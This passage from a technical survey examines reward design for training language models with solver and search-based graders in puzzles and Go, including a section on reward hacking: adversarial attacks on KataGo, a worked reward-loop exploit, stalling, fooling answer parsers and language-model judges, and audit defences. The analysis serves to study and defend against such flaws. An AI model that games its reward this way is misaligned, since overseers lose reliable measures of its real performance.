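| Retail | 43.4% | 55.3% |

The Airline result appears to come from a small sample. If each task had three trials, the two percentages fit a test of 23 tasks, with 32 successes in 69 trials for VPR and 24 for the outcome reward. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors if all the trials are treated as independent, and repeated trials of the same task make the true uncertainty larger. On its own, the Airline gain could be due to chance, but the similar gain in Retail makes that less likely. Yuan and colleagues also filtered the tasks and made their own test splits, so these scores are not comparable with other published results on the benchmark.

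The improvement did not carry over to Telecom, which the model had not seen in training. The VPR model succeeded in all three trials on 4.4% of Telecom tasks, compared with 7.0% for the untrained model. If every task were equally hard, these figures would correspond to single-trial success rates of about 35% and 41%. If the evaluation used all 114 Telecom tasks in the benchmark, the percentages correspond to five and eight tasks. A difference of three tasks is too small to show that training did harm, but it gives no sign of transfer either.

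A reference model can make mistakes that an exact solver cannot. It may misapply the company's rules or choose a poor action, and if it does so in a recognisable type of situation, the learner can pick up the same mistake. A reward that accepts only the reference model's choice would also mark equally good actions wrong, as the tree search did with equal openings in Tic-Tac-Toe. For example, an agent can often look up a customer's booking and the refund rules in either order, but only the reference model's order would be rewarded.

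Hidden information helps the reference model choose correctly but can make its grades less fair. Suppose the model is told at the start which flight the customer wants to cancel. It might cancel that flight immediately, while a sensible agent without this information would ask first. A reward that favours immediate cancellation would encourage the learner to guess. VPR's Minesweeper oracle avoids this problem by using only what the player can see. A fair reference for customer service would likewise need to judge an action by the information the learner had at the time, even when hidden information reveals a quicker route.

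As in the games, beating an outcome reward does not show that supplying rewards is the best use of the stronger model. Comparing against a learner fine-tuned on DeepSeek's own successful conversations would be more informative.

### What the substitutes require

An exact solver needs the rules of the game and enough computing time. It can grade a beginner's moves as accurately as an expert's, because its answer does not depend on who is playing.

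Rollouts require a learner that already succeeds reasonably often and an environment that can restart from any position. A value network needs extensive training in a simulator, on positions similar to those the language model will reach. Reward models built from search results need a reliable check on the final answer, and in *AgentRM* they also needed expert demonstrations to make the search productive. A stronger language model must already be able to do the task, perhaps with information that would be unavailable in real use.

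All of these substitutes also need testing for errors on the moves the learner makes. In a puzzle such as Rush Hour, a practitioner can compare a substitute's grades with exact distances on small boards before using it on larger ones. Customer service has no small version with an exact solution, so people would have to check a sample of the grades by hand.

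## Can the trained policy become better than its oracle?

Checking an oracle's grades can reveal its errors, but a policy trained on those grades still learns from the errors. Whether the policy can play better than the oracle depends mainly on whether the reward measures agreement with the oracle, game results, or both.

### Agreement as the only reward

VPR rewards a move for being in the oracle action set, and Yuan and colleagues add no bonus for winning. A policy therefore earns the highest reward by always choosing from that set. This does no harm in Sokoban, but in Minesweeper the least risky reveal is not always the best way to win.

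A constructed position with two mines left shows why. Hidden cells A, B, C and D lie in a row, and hidden cells E and F lie next to each other elsewhere. One visible number shows exactly one mine among A, B and C, and another shows exactly one among B, C and D. Known mines separate both groups from any other clue. Only five arrangements fit: B with E, B with F, C with E, C with F, and A with D.

| First cell opened | Risk of a mine | Boards won |
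|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% |
| E | 40% | 60% |

Opening A is safe in four of the five arrangements, and its number shows whether the next mine is at B or C. But the player still has to guess between E and F, and so wins in only two of the five. Opening E is safe in three arrangements, and the player wins in all three, because E's number shows whether F holds a mine. If F is clear, the mines must be at A and D. If F holds a mine, A is safe to open and its number shows where the remaining mine is. VPR gives A a reward of +1 and E a reward of 0, so it trains the model toward the move that wins less often.

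That position needs a larger board than Yuan and colleagues used, but a similar problem can arise on their five-by-five boards with five mines. Suppose the last three unresolved cells lie side by side along the edge and one of them holds a mine. Each has a risk of one third, so VPR rewards all three equally. If the player opens an end cell and survives, they can tell from its number whether the middle cell holds the mine, so they win two thirds of the time. If they open the middle cell and survive, its number is the same whichever end holds the mine. They are left with a 50-50 guess and win only one third of the time overall. A model could happen to tend to open an end cell first and do better than an oracle that breaks ties at random, but it would not learn to do so from the reward.

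The oracle won 78.6% of boards by itself, and Yuan and colleagues do not estimate how many of its losses better play would have avoided. It uncovered 96.9% of the safe cells on average, so it must have uncovered about 86% on the boards it lost, with about three of the 20 safe cells still covered. A program could probably search such small endgames for the move with the best chance of winning. That would give VPR a better oracle without changing the training method.

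When an oracle's answers vary from one query to the next, training a policy to agree with it can make the policy either better or worse than the oracle. The policy with the highest reward picks the move that the oracle accepts most often. In the simplified Tic-Tac-Toe calculation, the 100-simulation search rewarded each drawing reply to a centre opening more often than each losing one, so a fully trained policy would always choose a drawing reply and play better there than the search. In the position with two opposite corners, the search favoured the losing corners. A fully trained policy would always choose one of them, while the search chose one only 44% of the time.

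### CAST's theorem about the combined reward

CAST adds the solver's score to an outcome advantage, so its best policy need not copy the solver. Wang and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the average update follows the gradient of

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{task}}\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(\pi_\theta, \pi_S)\big], \qquad H(\pi_\theta, \pi_S) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid s).$$

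The first term is the model's average reward for winning. In the second, $\pi_S$ is the solver's policy and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model often chooses moves that the solver would rarely choose. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the second term pushes the model toward the solver's policy, and is proportional to $\alpha$, the weight on the solver's score.

A solver returns distances, so the theorem has to supply the probabilities. It assumes the following:

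1. The solver's probability for a move is $\pi_S(a \mid s) = \exp(A_S(s,a)/\tau)$, where $A_S$ is the move's advantage under the solver and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the solver prefers better moves.
2. These advantages are no larger than about 1 in size, so that the asinh compression is close to a straight line.
3. GRPO's outcome advantage is an unbiased estimate of the true task advantage, up to a constant factor.
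4. The update from the solver's score treats the mix of boards as fixed, although the model's moves affect which boards it sees.

The exact solvers in the paper do not satisfy the probability formula as written. A perfect move has an advantage of 0, so the formula would give it a probability of $e^0 = 1$, leaving no probability for any other move. Dividing by the sum over all moves turns the values into proper probabilities. This shifts the log-probability of every move in a position by the same amount, which does not change the average update.

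The assumption of small advantages is also rough. An ordinary step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, so its advantage is −2. The straight-line approximation scores it −0.53, while asinh scores it −0.88. For a fatal push from twelve steps away, the scores are −8.3 and −3.18 respectively. Wang and colleagues handle this by letting $\beta$ vary from move to move.

These repairs make the theorem less specific to solvers. Any fixed set of scores can be turned into probabilities this way, so the same argument would apply to a bad scoring rule. The theorem still shows that CAST balances winning against choosing high-scoring moves.

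### When should the model disagree with the solver?

Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the best policy in a given position:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_S(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A_{\text{task}}(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{b}\pi_S(b \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A_{\text{task}}(s,b)/\beta\big)}.$$

The solver's probabilities are the starting point, and the task advantage $A_{\text{task}}$ raises or lowers them. Suppose the solver gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the second has a task advantage 0.5 higher than the first. At $\beta = 1$, the second move's probability is

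$$\frac{0.2\,e^{0.5}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{0.5}} \approx 29\%.$$

With a smaller $\beta$, the result of the game counts for more.

| $\beta$ | Second move, by the formula | Second move, under the theorem's own objective |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 29% | 0% |
| 0.36 | 50% | Any share is equally good |
| 0.2 | 75% | 100% |

The last column differs because the formula solves a slightly different problem from CAST's, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The formula's objective penalizes the KL divergence between the model's policy and the solver's. This divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the model's policy, which measures how spread out its choices are. CAST's objective has no entropy term, so its optimum puts all the probability on the move with the highest combined score. Adding an entropy bonus to CAST's training would make the formula apply.

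CAST's default weight of 0.1 gives the outcome considerable influence. In the earlier batch of ten moves, a step in the wrong direction scores 1.41 less than a good step after rescaling, and the weight reduces this gap to 0.14. If two of eight attempts succeed, a move that raises the chance of winning by 6 percentage points gains about the same amount from the outcome advantage. Training should therefore favour a detour, on average, if it raises the chance of winning by more than 6 points.

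The formula shows only that the student can disagree with the solver, which is weaker than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the student can surpass it. In Sokoban and Rush Hour, no model can win more often than an exact solver. Minesweeper leaves room for improvement, because the solver sometimes has to guess. Wang and colleagues do not report their Minesweeper solver's win rate, so their results can't show whether any student came close to it.

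The Sokoban solver might also be imperfect if it used weighted A* instead of plain A*. Weighted A* multiplies its distance estimates by a factor, and its solution can be longer than the shortest one by up to that factor. With a factor of 1.5, it could report any distance from 10 to 15 for a board ten steps from a solution. If it reported 10 before a perfect move and 13 after it, the move would score −3.

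### Too much weight on a perfect solver

In Wang and colleagues' Sokoban tests, success kept improving throughout training only when the weight $\alpha$ was 0.1. With smaller weights, the model behaved much as it did with an outcome reward alone, learning slowly and levelling off at a lower success rate. Larger weights made the training reward unstable and led to an early peak and then a decline.

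If the distances were exact, the solver made no mistakes that could explain the model's decline, and copying it perfectly would have solved every board. The model may have declined because a distance measures how well a perfect player could continue, while the student will continue less well. A large weight may also make the model commit to a few moves too early, since the objective has no entropy bonus. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one game.

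### Learning from values instead of labels

Imitation learning researchers studied whether a policy can outperform its expert well before language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the states that the learner visits. One of the experts in the paper was a near-optimal planning program for the video game Super Mario Bros., an early example of a search-based teacher.

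A learner trained only on the expert's own games can make mistakes that compound. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. DAgger reduces the excess to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states collected during training and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's remaining cost. In a 30-step game with an error rate of 2%, the first bound is 18. If each mistake adds at most two steps, the second is 1.2 plus a constant that does not grow with the game's length. Both bounds limit how far the learner can fall behind the expert, but they don't guarantee that it will overtake the expert.

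DAgger also treats every disagreement alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving beside a cliff. A policy that drives straight off might look like a good imitation, because the expert would also steer straight once the car was falling. Their method, AggreVaTe, learns from the cost of an action instead:

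1. The learner plays up to a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries an action there.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. Training uses the total cost from that point on to teach the learner which actions are cheap.

The change from labels to values can let the learner improve on its teacher. Wang and colleagues quote an identity that gives the exact condition, known as the performance difference lemma. For a learner $\pi$ and an oracle $O$,

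$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{O}(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A^{O}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The learner beats the oracle only if its actions have a positive total advantage, on average, over the oracle's policy. At least one of its actions must therefore lead to a better result than the oracle's choice would when the oracle plays the rest of the game.

The six-cell Minesweeper position meets this condition. If the oracle opens A and plays on, it wins 40% of the time. If the learner opens E and the oracle then takes over, they win 60% of the time, so E has an advantage of +0.2. VPR's labels train the learner to open A, while values from the same imperfect oracle would train it to open E. With an exact shortest-path solver as the oracle, no action has a positive advantage, so training on its values can't make the learner better than the solver.

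*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point through AggreVaTe's error term. That term can be negative if the learner's class of policies contains one that improves on the expert in the states it visits. AggreVaTe then acts like one approximate step of policy iteration, which improves a policy by choosing the best action according to its values. DAgger is the special case in which the cost is disagreement with the expert, so the expert's cost is zero and no learner can have a lower one.

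CAST's Minesweeper score contains some information of this kind because it depends on whether the solver would go on to win. But the score has no finite value in the most useful cases, where the solver would lose from the current board and the learner finds a move that saves the game.

### A teacher that is too good or too weak

Values from an oracle can mislead a learner that can't play as well as the oracle. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. The oracle can drive the short road, so that road gets a good value. If no policy available to the learner can stay on it, AggreVaTe may still train the learner to take it and drive off the edge. The Sokoban player who pushes a box along a wall to save four steps faces the same problem.

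A weak oracle causes the opposite problem. Suppose one move leads to a position with an excellent reply that the oracle always overlooks. The oracle then finishes badly after this move, so it gives the move a low value. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) prove that a learner trained on such values can miss improvements of any size, even ones that require changing only one of its decisions.

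Their method, LOLS, sometimes lets the teacher finish and sometimes the learner. They tested it on parsing, in which a program builds a sentence's grammatical structure one decision at a time. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained parser attached to the correct parent word. In every case, the learner made the decisions leading up to the one under evaluation.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either may finish (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
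|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Picks arbitrary legal actions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture lost almost nothing with an optimal teacher, gained 3 points with a suboptimal one, and gained almost 14 points with one that picked arbitrary legal actions. These parsers were small models trained on a task with human-labelled answers, so the numbers may not carry over to language models in games. The findings still support combining an oracle's judgement with the learner's own results, as CAST does.

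Chang and colleagues guarantee that the learner either performs about as well as the teacher and can gain little by changing any single decision, or performs substantially better than the teacher. The guarantee does not cover how long learning takes. They also construct a problem in which the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve grows as $2^T$.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applies these ideas to language models and identifies a theoretical problem with adding the two kinds of advantage. Its solution is to learn from the teacher's values for a set number of iterations, then switch to a version of PPO. Something similar may be worth trying with CAST, because a large solver weight in its Sokoban experiments helped early in training but did harm later. Starting with a high weight and lowering it might combine fast learning with a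 better final policy, but Wang and colleagues report only fixed weights.

### A search that improves with the learner

Expert iteration, the method Anthony and colleagues used for Hex, improves the oracle during training. Their search became far stronger once the trained network guided it, so a new network trained on the guided search's moves could surpass the original search.

The cycle keeps improving the network until search no longer finds better choices than the network makes alone, or until the network can't learn the improvements.

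A fixed solver gives the same answer however well the student plays. During training, VPR executes whichever of four candidate moves the oracle grades highest, so this selection cannot correct the oracle's errors.

A language model could guide a tree search in place of the small Hex network, but this would take far more computation. If each simulation required one response from the model, grading 20 moves with 1,000 simulations each would take 20,000 responses. An exact Sokoban solver needs no model responses and already finds perfect solutions, so expert iteration makes more sense for games such as Go, where no exact solver exists and a better search can still improve the teacher.

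### How close are the students to this limit?

The students trained with VPR and CAST perform far worse than their exact oracles. In Sokoban, for example, VPR's student solved 28.4% of its boards and CAST's student solved 77.0% of its easier boards, while an exact solver can solve all of them.

VPR's student won 32.6% of Minesweeper boards. It could more than double that score by copying the flawed oracle perfectly, including its mistakes. A better oracle might help slightly, but the larger problem is that these small models have not yet learned to match the current oracles.

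The 100-simulation search in Tic-Tac-Toe is a possible exception, since its student may have declined to the level of a poor teacher.

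## Can the learner exploit a search-based verifier?

Training makes any rewarded behaviour more likely, including behaviour rewarded because of a fault in the grading. The random and systematic errors discussed earlier can arise whatever the learner does, but in reward hacking the learner's own choices make the errors more frequent as training goes on.

A learner could exploit three kinds of flaw in a search-based verifier. The search can evaluate a position incorrectly, the formula that turns that evaluation into a reward can reward useless behaviour, and the program that reads the model's answers can accept answers it should reject. The VPR and CAST papers report no learner exploiting any of these flaws. Their exact solvers make few mistakes to exploit, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

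### Overrated moves

Suppose an engine's score for a move is the true value plus an error that recurs every time, $\hat Q = Q + e$. Training favours the move with the highest score, which tends to have both a good true value and a flattering error. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected share of a move's apparent lead over the average move that is really error is

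$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

If the true values of the legal moves have a spread of 10 percentage points of winning chance and the errors have a spread of 5, error accounts for a fifth of the lead. If the true values have a spread of only 1 point and the spread of the errors is still 5, error accounts for 96% of the lead.

Errors of this kind do little damage by themselves, because the highest-scoring move is still the most likely to be best. An engine that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong about some rare type of position is more dangerous. A learner that comes across such a position can earn a high score for a bad move and then play it more often. Because these positions are rare, the engine's average accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

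### How a weak player beats a superhuman engine

The strongest Go engines have blind spots of this sort. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a different group from the CAST team, attacked KataGo, the engine that later trained the language model LoGos. A neural network guides KataGo's tree search. The attacker was a second program, the adversary, which could only place stones or pass like any other player. It trained as follows:

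1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see its internal weights.
3. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo, and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

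Repeating the training against the repaired engine produced a different strategy. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how this adversary did against KataGo without the passing repair. A visit is one step of the tree search.

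| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each covers only 50 games.

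The adversary loses to amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### An opponent is not a grader

The Go experiments show that KataGo, a strong engine, has blind spots. But the adversary played against KataGo and earned its reward by winning real games, so the experiments don't show a language model exploiting an engine that supplies its reward.

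A learner graded by KataGo could acquire the same blind spot. KataGo rates the ring positions as nearly won for the player who owns the ring, so the learner could earn high rewards for building one and then lose to anyone who knew how to attack it.

Whether training would also steer the learner toward such positions depends on how it assigns credit. If it adds up rewards over a game, a move that leads to an overrated position can get credit for every inflated score that follows. If it compares several moves from the same position and counts only the immediate score, as VPR and the chess studies do, an error that inflates every move's score equally cancels out, and only an error that favours one move over its alternatives changes the policy. VPR's selection step weakens this protection somewhat, because training continues from positions the oracle may have overrated.

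The Go adversary also trained with far more computation than the language models have so far. The ring strategy took 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip, or about nine months on a machine with eight of them. VPR's Sokoban model received 100 updates on one machine with eight newer chips. But the passing trick took only 20 chip-days, so finding a simple weakness may not take much computation.

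### What happened when researchers repaired the engine

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the engine's practice games played against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.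 The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended engine.

| Defended engine | New attack | Engine's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 visits | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 visits | 42% |
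| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from an early adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from an early adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. The network's input includes the moves this rule forbids, so it has the information needed to avoid the mistake.

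Extra search almost eliminated one of these attacks, but others still won about half their games. The transformer result also rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because an engine trained this way plays only against an opponent that shares its misunderstandings.

Each defence worked well against the attack it had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, the engine quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Someone who repairs a verifier after each training run would face a similar problem, because the next learner can adapt to the repaired version.

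### A loop that earns reward

An exact search can still produce an exploitable reward. The earlier discussion of shaping showed that CAST's asinh scores do not cancel when a player undoes a mistake. The calculation below, which is not in the CAST paper, shows how much a learner could gain from this if training summed the scores over an episode.

Take a move that adds 2 to the cost-to-go, followed by two moves that each remove 1. The board is as far from a solution as it was at the start. The raw scores sum to zero:

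$$-2 + 1 + 1 = 0.$$

After compression they do not:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(-2) + 2\operatorname{asinh}(1) = -1.44 + 0.88 + 0.88 = +0.32.$$

The compression shrinks one large loss by more than it shrinks several small gains. The surplus grows with the size of the mistake.

| Steps lost in one move, then regained one at a time | Raw total | Total after asinh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | +2.09 |
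| 10 | 0 | +5.82 |

Suppose a player is twelve steps from a solution and has 30 turns. Solving the board directly earns 12 × 0.88, or 10.6. If the board allows a cycle that loses five steps at once and regains them one by one, the player could repeat it three times, still solve the puzzle on the last turn, and earn 16.9. Dividing every score by the same batch average, as CAST does, would not change which plan earns more. Discounting later rewards would help only if the discount were steep, because even the smallest loop in the table has a positive total at any discount factor above about 0.87.

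CAST avoids this weakness because it credits each turn separately, so the bad move gets −1.44 when the model makes it. The weakness would appear if someone used CAST's scores in a training program that sums future rewards, as many do by default.

One repair is to compress the distance before taking the difference, so that the reward is $\operatorname{asinh}(N(s)) - \operatorname{asinh}(N(s'))$. Without discounting, these rewards sum to zero around any loop. However, progress far from the goal earns much less than progress near it. A step from twelve to eleven would earn 0.09, and the final step would earn 0.88.

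### Stalling and harmless flags

Crediting each turn alone doesn't close every gap. In CAST's version of Sokoban, walking into a wall wastes a turn but scores 0. Suppose the model meets a kind of board it can't read, twelve steps from a solution. It finds a good move 40% of the time, steps the wrong way 50% of the time and makes a fatal push 10% of the time. Its average compressed score is

$$0.4(0.88) + 0.5(-0.88) + 0.1(-3.18) = -0.41.$$

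Walking into the wall would score better than a bad move, and a good move scores better still. A model that can learn to recognise good moves therefore gains nothing by stalling, but one that can't will get a higher score from the solver by doing nothing.

The outcome reward discourages stalling, because an attempt that stalls until the turns run out fails. But it has no effect when all eight attempts at a board fail, which is most likely on boards the model can't read. Wang and colleagues found that success on Sokoban kept rising at their default weight, so stalling cannot have been widespread there. VPR removes this particular loophole by giving illegal moves a reward of −1.

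VPR also has a small gap in Minesweeper. Its oracle accepts safe reveals and flags on cells that are certain to hold mines, but Yuan and colleagues count a board as won once every safe cell is open, with or without flags. A model can therefore earn full reward for a turn that brings it no closer to winning. The harm is limited because the boards have only five mines, so five flags and 20 reveals take exactly the 25 actions that the evaluation allows. On a larger board with a tighter limit, the same habit could make the model lose games.

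The score a bounded search gives to positions it cannot solve in time can also distort what the learner learns. If the score is neutral, the learner can escape penalties by making a position too complicated for the search to solve in time. If the search scores these positions as losses, the learner may avoid hard positions that it could have won.

### Faults in the program that reads the answer

VPR's parser extracts one action from between two tags, and CAST's parser reads the last marked block in the response. The Sokoban solver therefore receives only one of four directions, and persuasive text has no effect on the grade.

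The customer-service experiment in the VPR paper gives the learner more room to exploit the verifier. At each point in the conversation, the expert model proposes three reference actions, and the learner earns +1 for matching any of them. For requests to look up or change records, a program puts the actions in a standard form and checks for an exact match. For messages to the customer, a language model judges whether the meaning matches. A learner could try to satisfy that judge with a vague message, or with one that combines several possible replies.

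Yuan and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and their evaluation provides some evidence against it. They tested the finished model without the expert and scored it with the benchmark's deterministic checks, leaving out the natural-language criteria. The gains on held-out Airline and Retail tasks would be hard to explain if the model had learned only how to get high scores from the judge. These gains do not rule out a smaller amount of exploitation alongside real improvement.

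Models exploit faulty scoring programs when the faults are easy to find. Egashira and colleagues produced one such case, the "python" collapse, with a rule-based arithmetic checker. A language-model judge can also mislead a learner. One of the models in Cai and colleagues' study got worse when such a judge was its only source of reward.

GRPO can magnify a rare exploit because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If one of eight answers earns reward by triggering a fault in the verifier and the other seven fail, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would. The danger is therefore greatest on hard problems, where few correct answers compete with the exploit. However, the exploit must first appear in a sampled group. Assuming independent answers, a phrase that appears in 12.8% of answers turns up in about two thirds of groups of eight,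 while one that appears in 0.1% turns up in fewer than one group in a hundred.

### When the reward rises and success falls

The usual warning sign is overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while true performance gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by optimizing language models against learned reward models and measuring quality with a larger, fixed reward model in place of human judgement. The score from the smaller reward model kept improving, while the measured quality rose at first and then fell. The arithmetic checker that accepted approximate answers led to a milder form of overoptimization, in which the reward reached its maximum and accuracy stopped improving.

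Researchers can check for exploitation of a search-based verifier by plotting the solver's score and the win rate separately throughout training. The closest test so far is CAST's Rush Hour experiment with a learned value network in place of the exact solver, because the language model could exploit the network's errors. Success did not drop late in training, which is encouraging, but the outcome reward was present throughout, and a longer run might have ended differently.

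A gap between the two curves does not prove that the search is wrong, because success also declined in CAST's weight sweep when an exact solver had too much influence.

### Defences and their limits

Keeping an outcome reward limits how much a learner can gain from an incorrect grade. In the earlier example with CAST's default weight, the outcome reward would, on average, outweigh the solver's mistaken grade in favor of a move whenever that move lowered the chance of winning by more than 6 percentage points. Smaller errors would still be rewarded, and several of them in one game could add up. VPR lacks this safeguard. Where a language model also judges the outcome, the learner may be able to exploit both rewards at once.

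A second search can audit the first. It should examine moves from the learner's current play, because an exploit that was rare at the start may be common later. If a fault affects one move in a thousand, a random audit needs about 3,000 moves for a 95% chance of including an affected one. Once the fault affects one move in ten, 29 moves give the same chance.

The Go results suggest that the auditor should differ from the grader in more than its search budget. A deeper search with the same network can repeat the same misjudgement, and a transformer trained by the same general method was also vulnerable. A different engine would still catch some errors. Without further training, the ring adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its win rate fell partly because it mispredicted their replies, so the figures probably overstate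 how well these engines handle the ring. An exact solver is a better auditor than another engine where it can handle a smaller version of the game.

Deep search takes a lot of compute, so a trainer could reserve it for surprising moves, such as those that the untrained model almost never played but the current model plays often. If 5% of moves get 10,000 simulations and the rest get 1,000, the average is 1,450 per move. No one has tried this with a language model. The engine's own confidence would be a poor way to choose which moves to check, because KataGo was often most confident just before it lost its ring. A sudden change in how often the learner plays a type of move doesn't depend on the engine's evaluation, though it will also flag good moves that the learner has newly discovered.

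The most dependable safeguard is a test that shares nothing with the reward. VPR and CAST measure how often the model solves puzzles without the oracle, and exploitation alone could not have raised those rates. Tests in Go and chess need more care. The position test for LoGos relies on KataGo's own recommendations, so a model would score higher for sharing KataGo's blind spots. Games against other engines are a better test, but those engines may have the same blind spots. Human amateurs quickly revealed the Go adversary's weakness, although it had beaten one of the strongest programs.

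A test is also no longer independent if the trainer keeps using it to choose between saved versions of the model. Picking the highest of many scores favours versions that were lucky or that benefit from the test's faults, so the final measurement should come from games not used in the selection.
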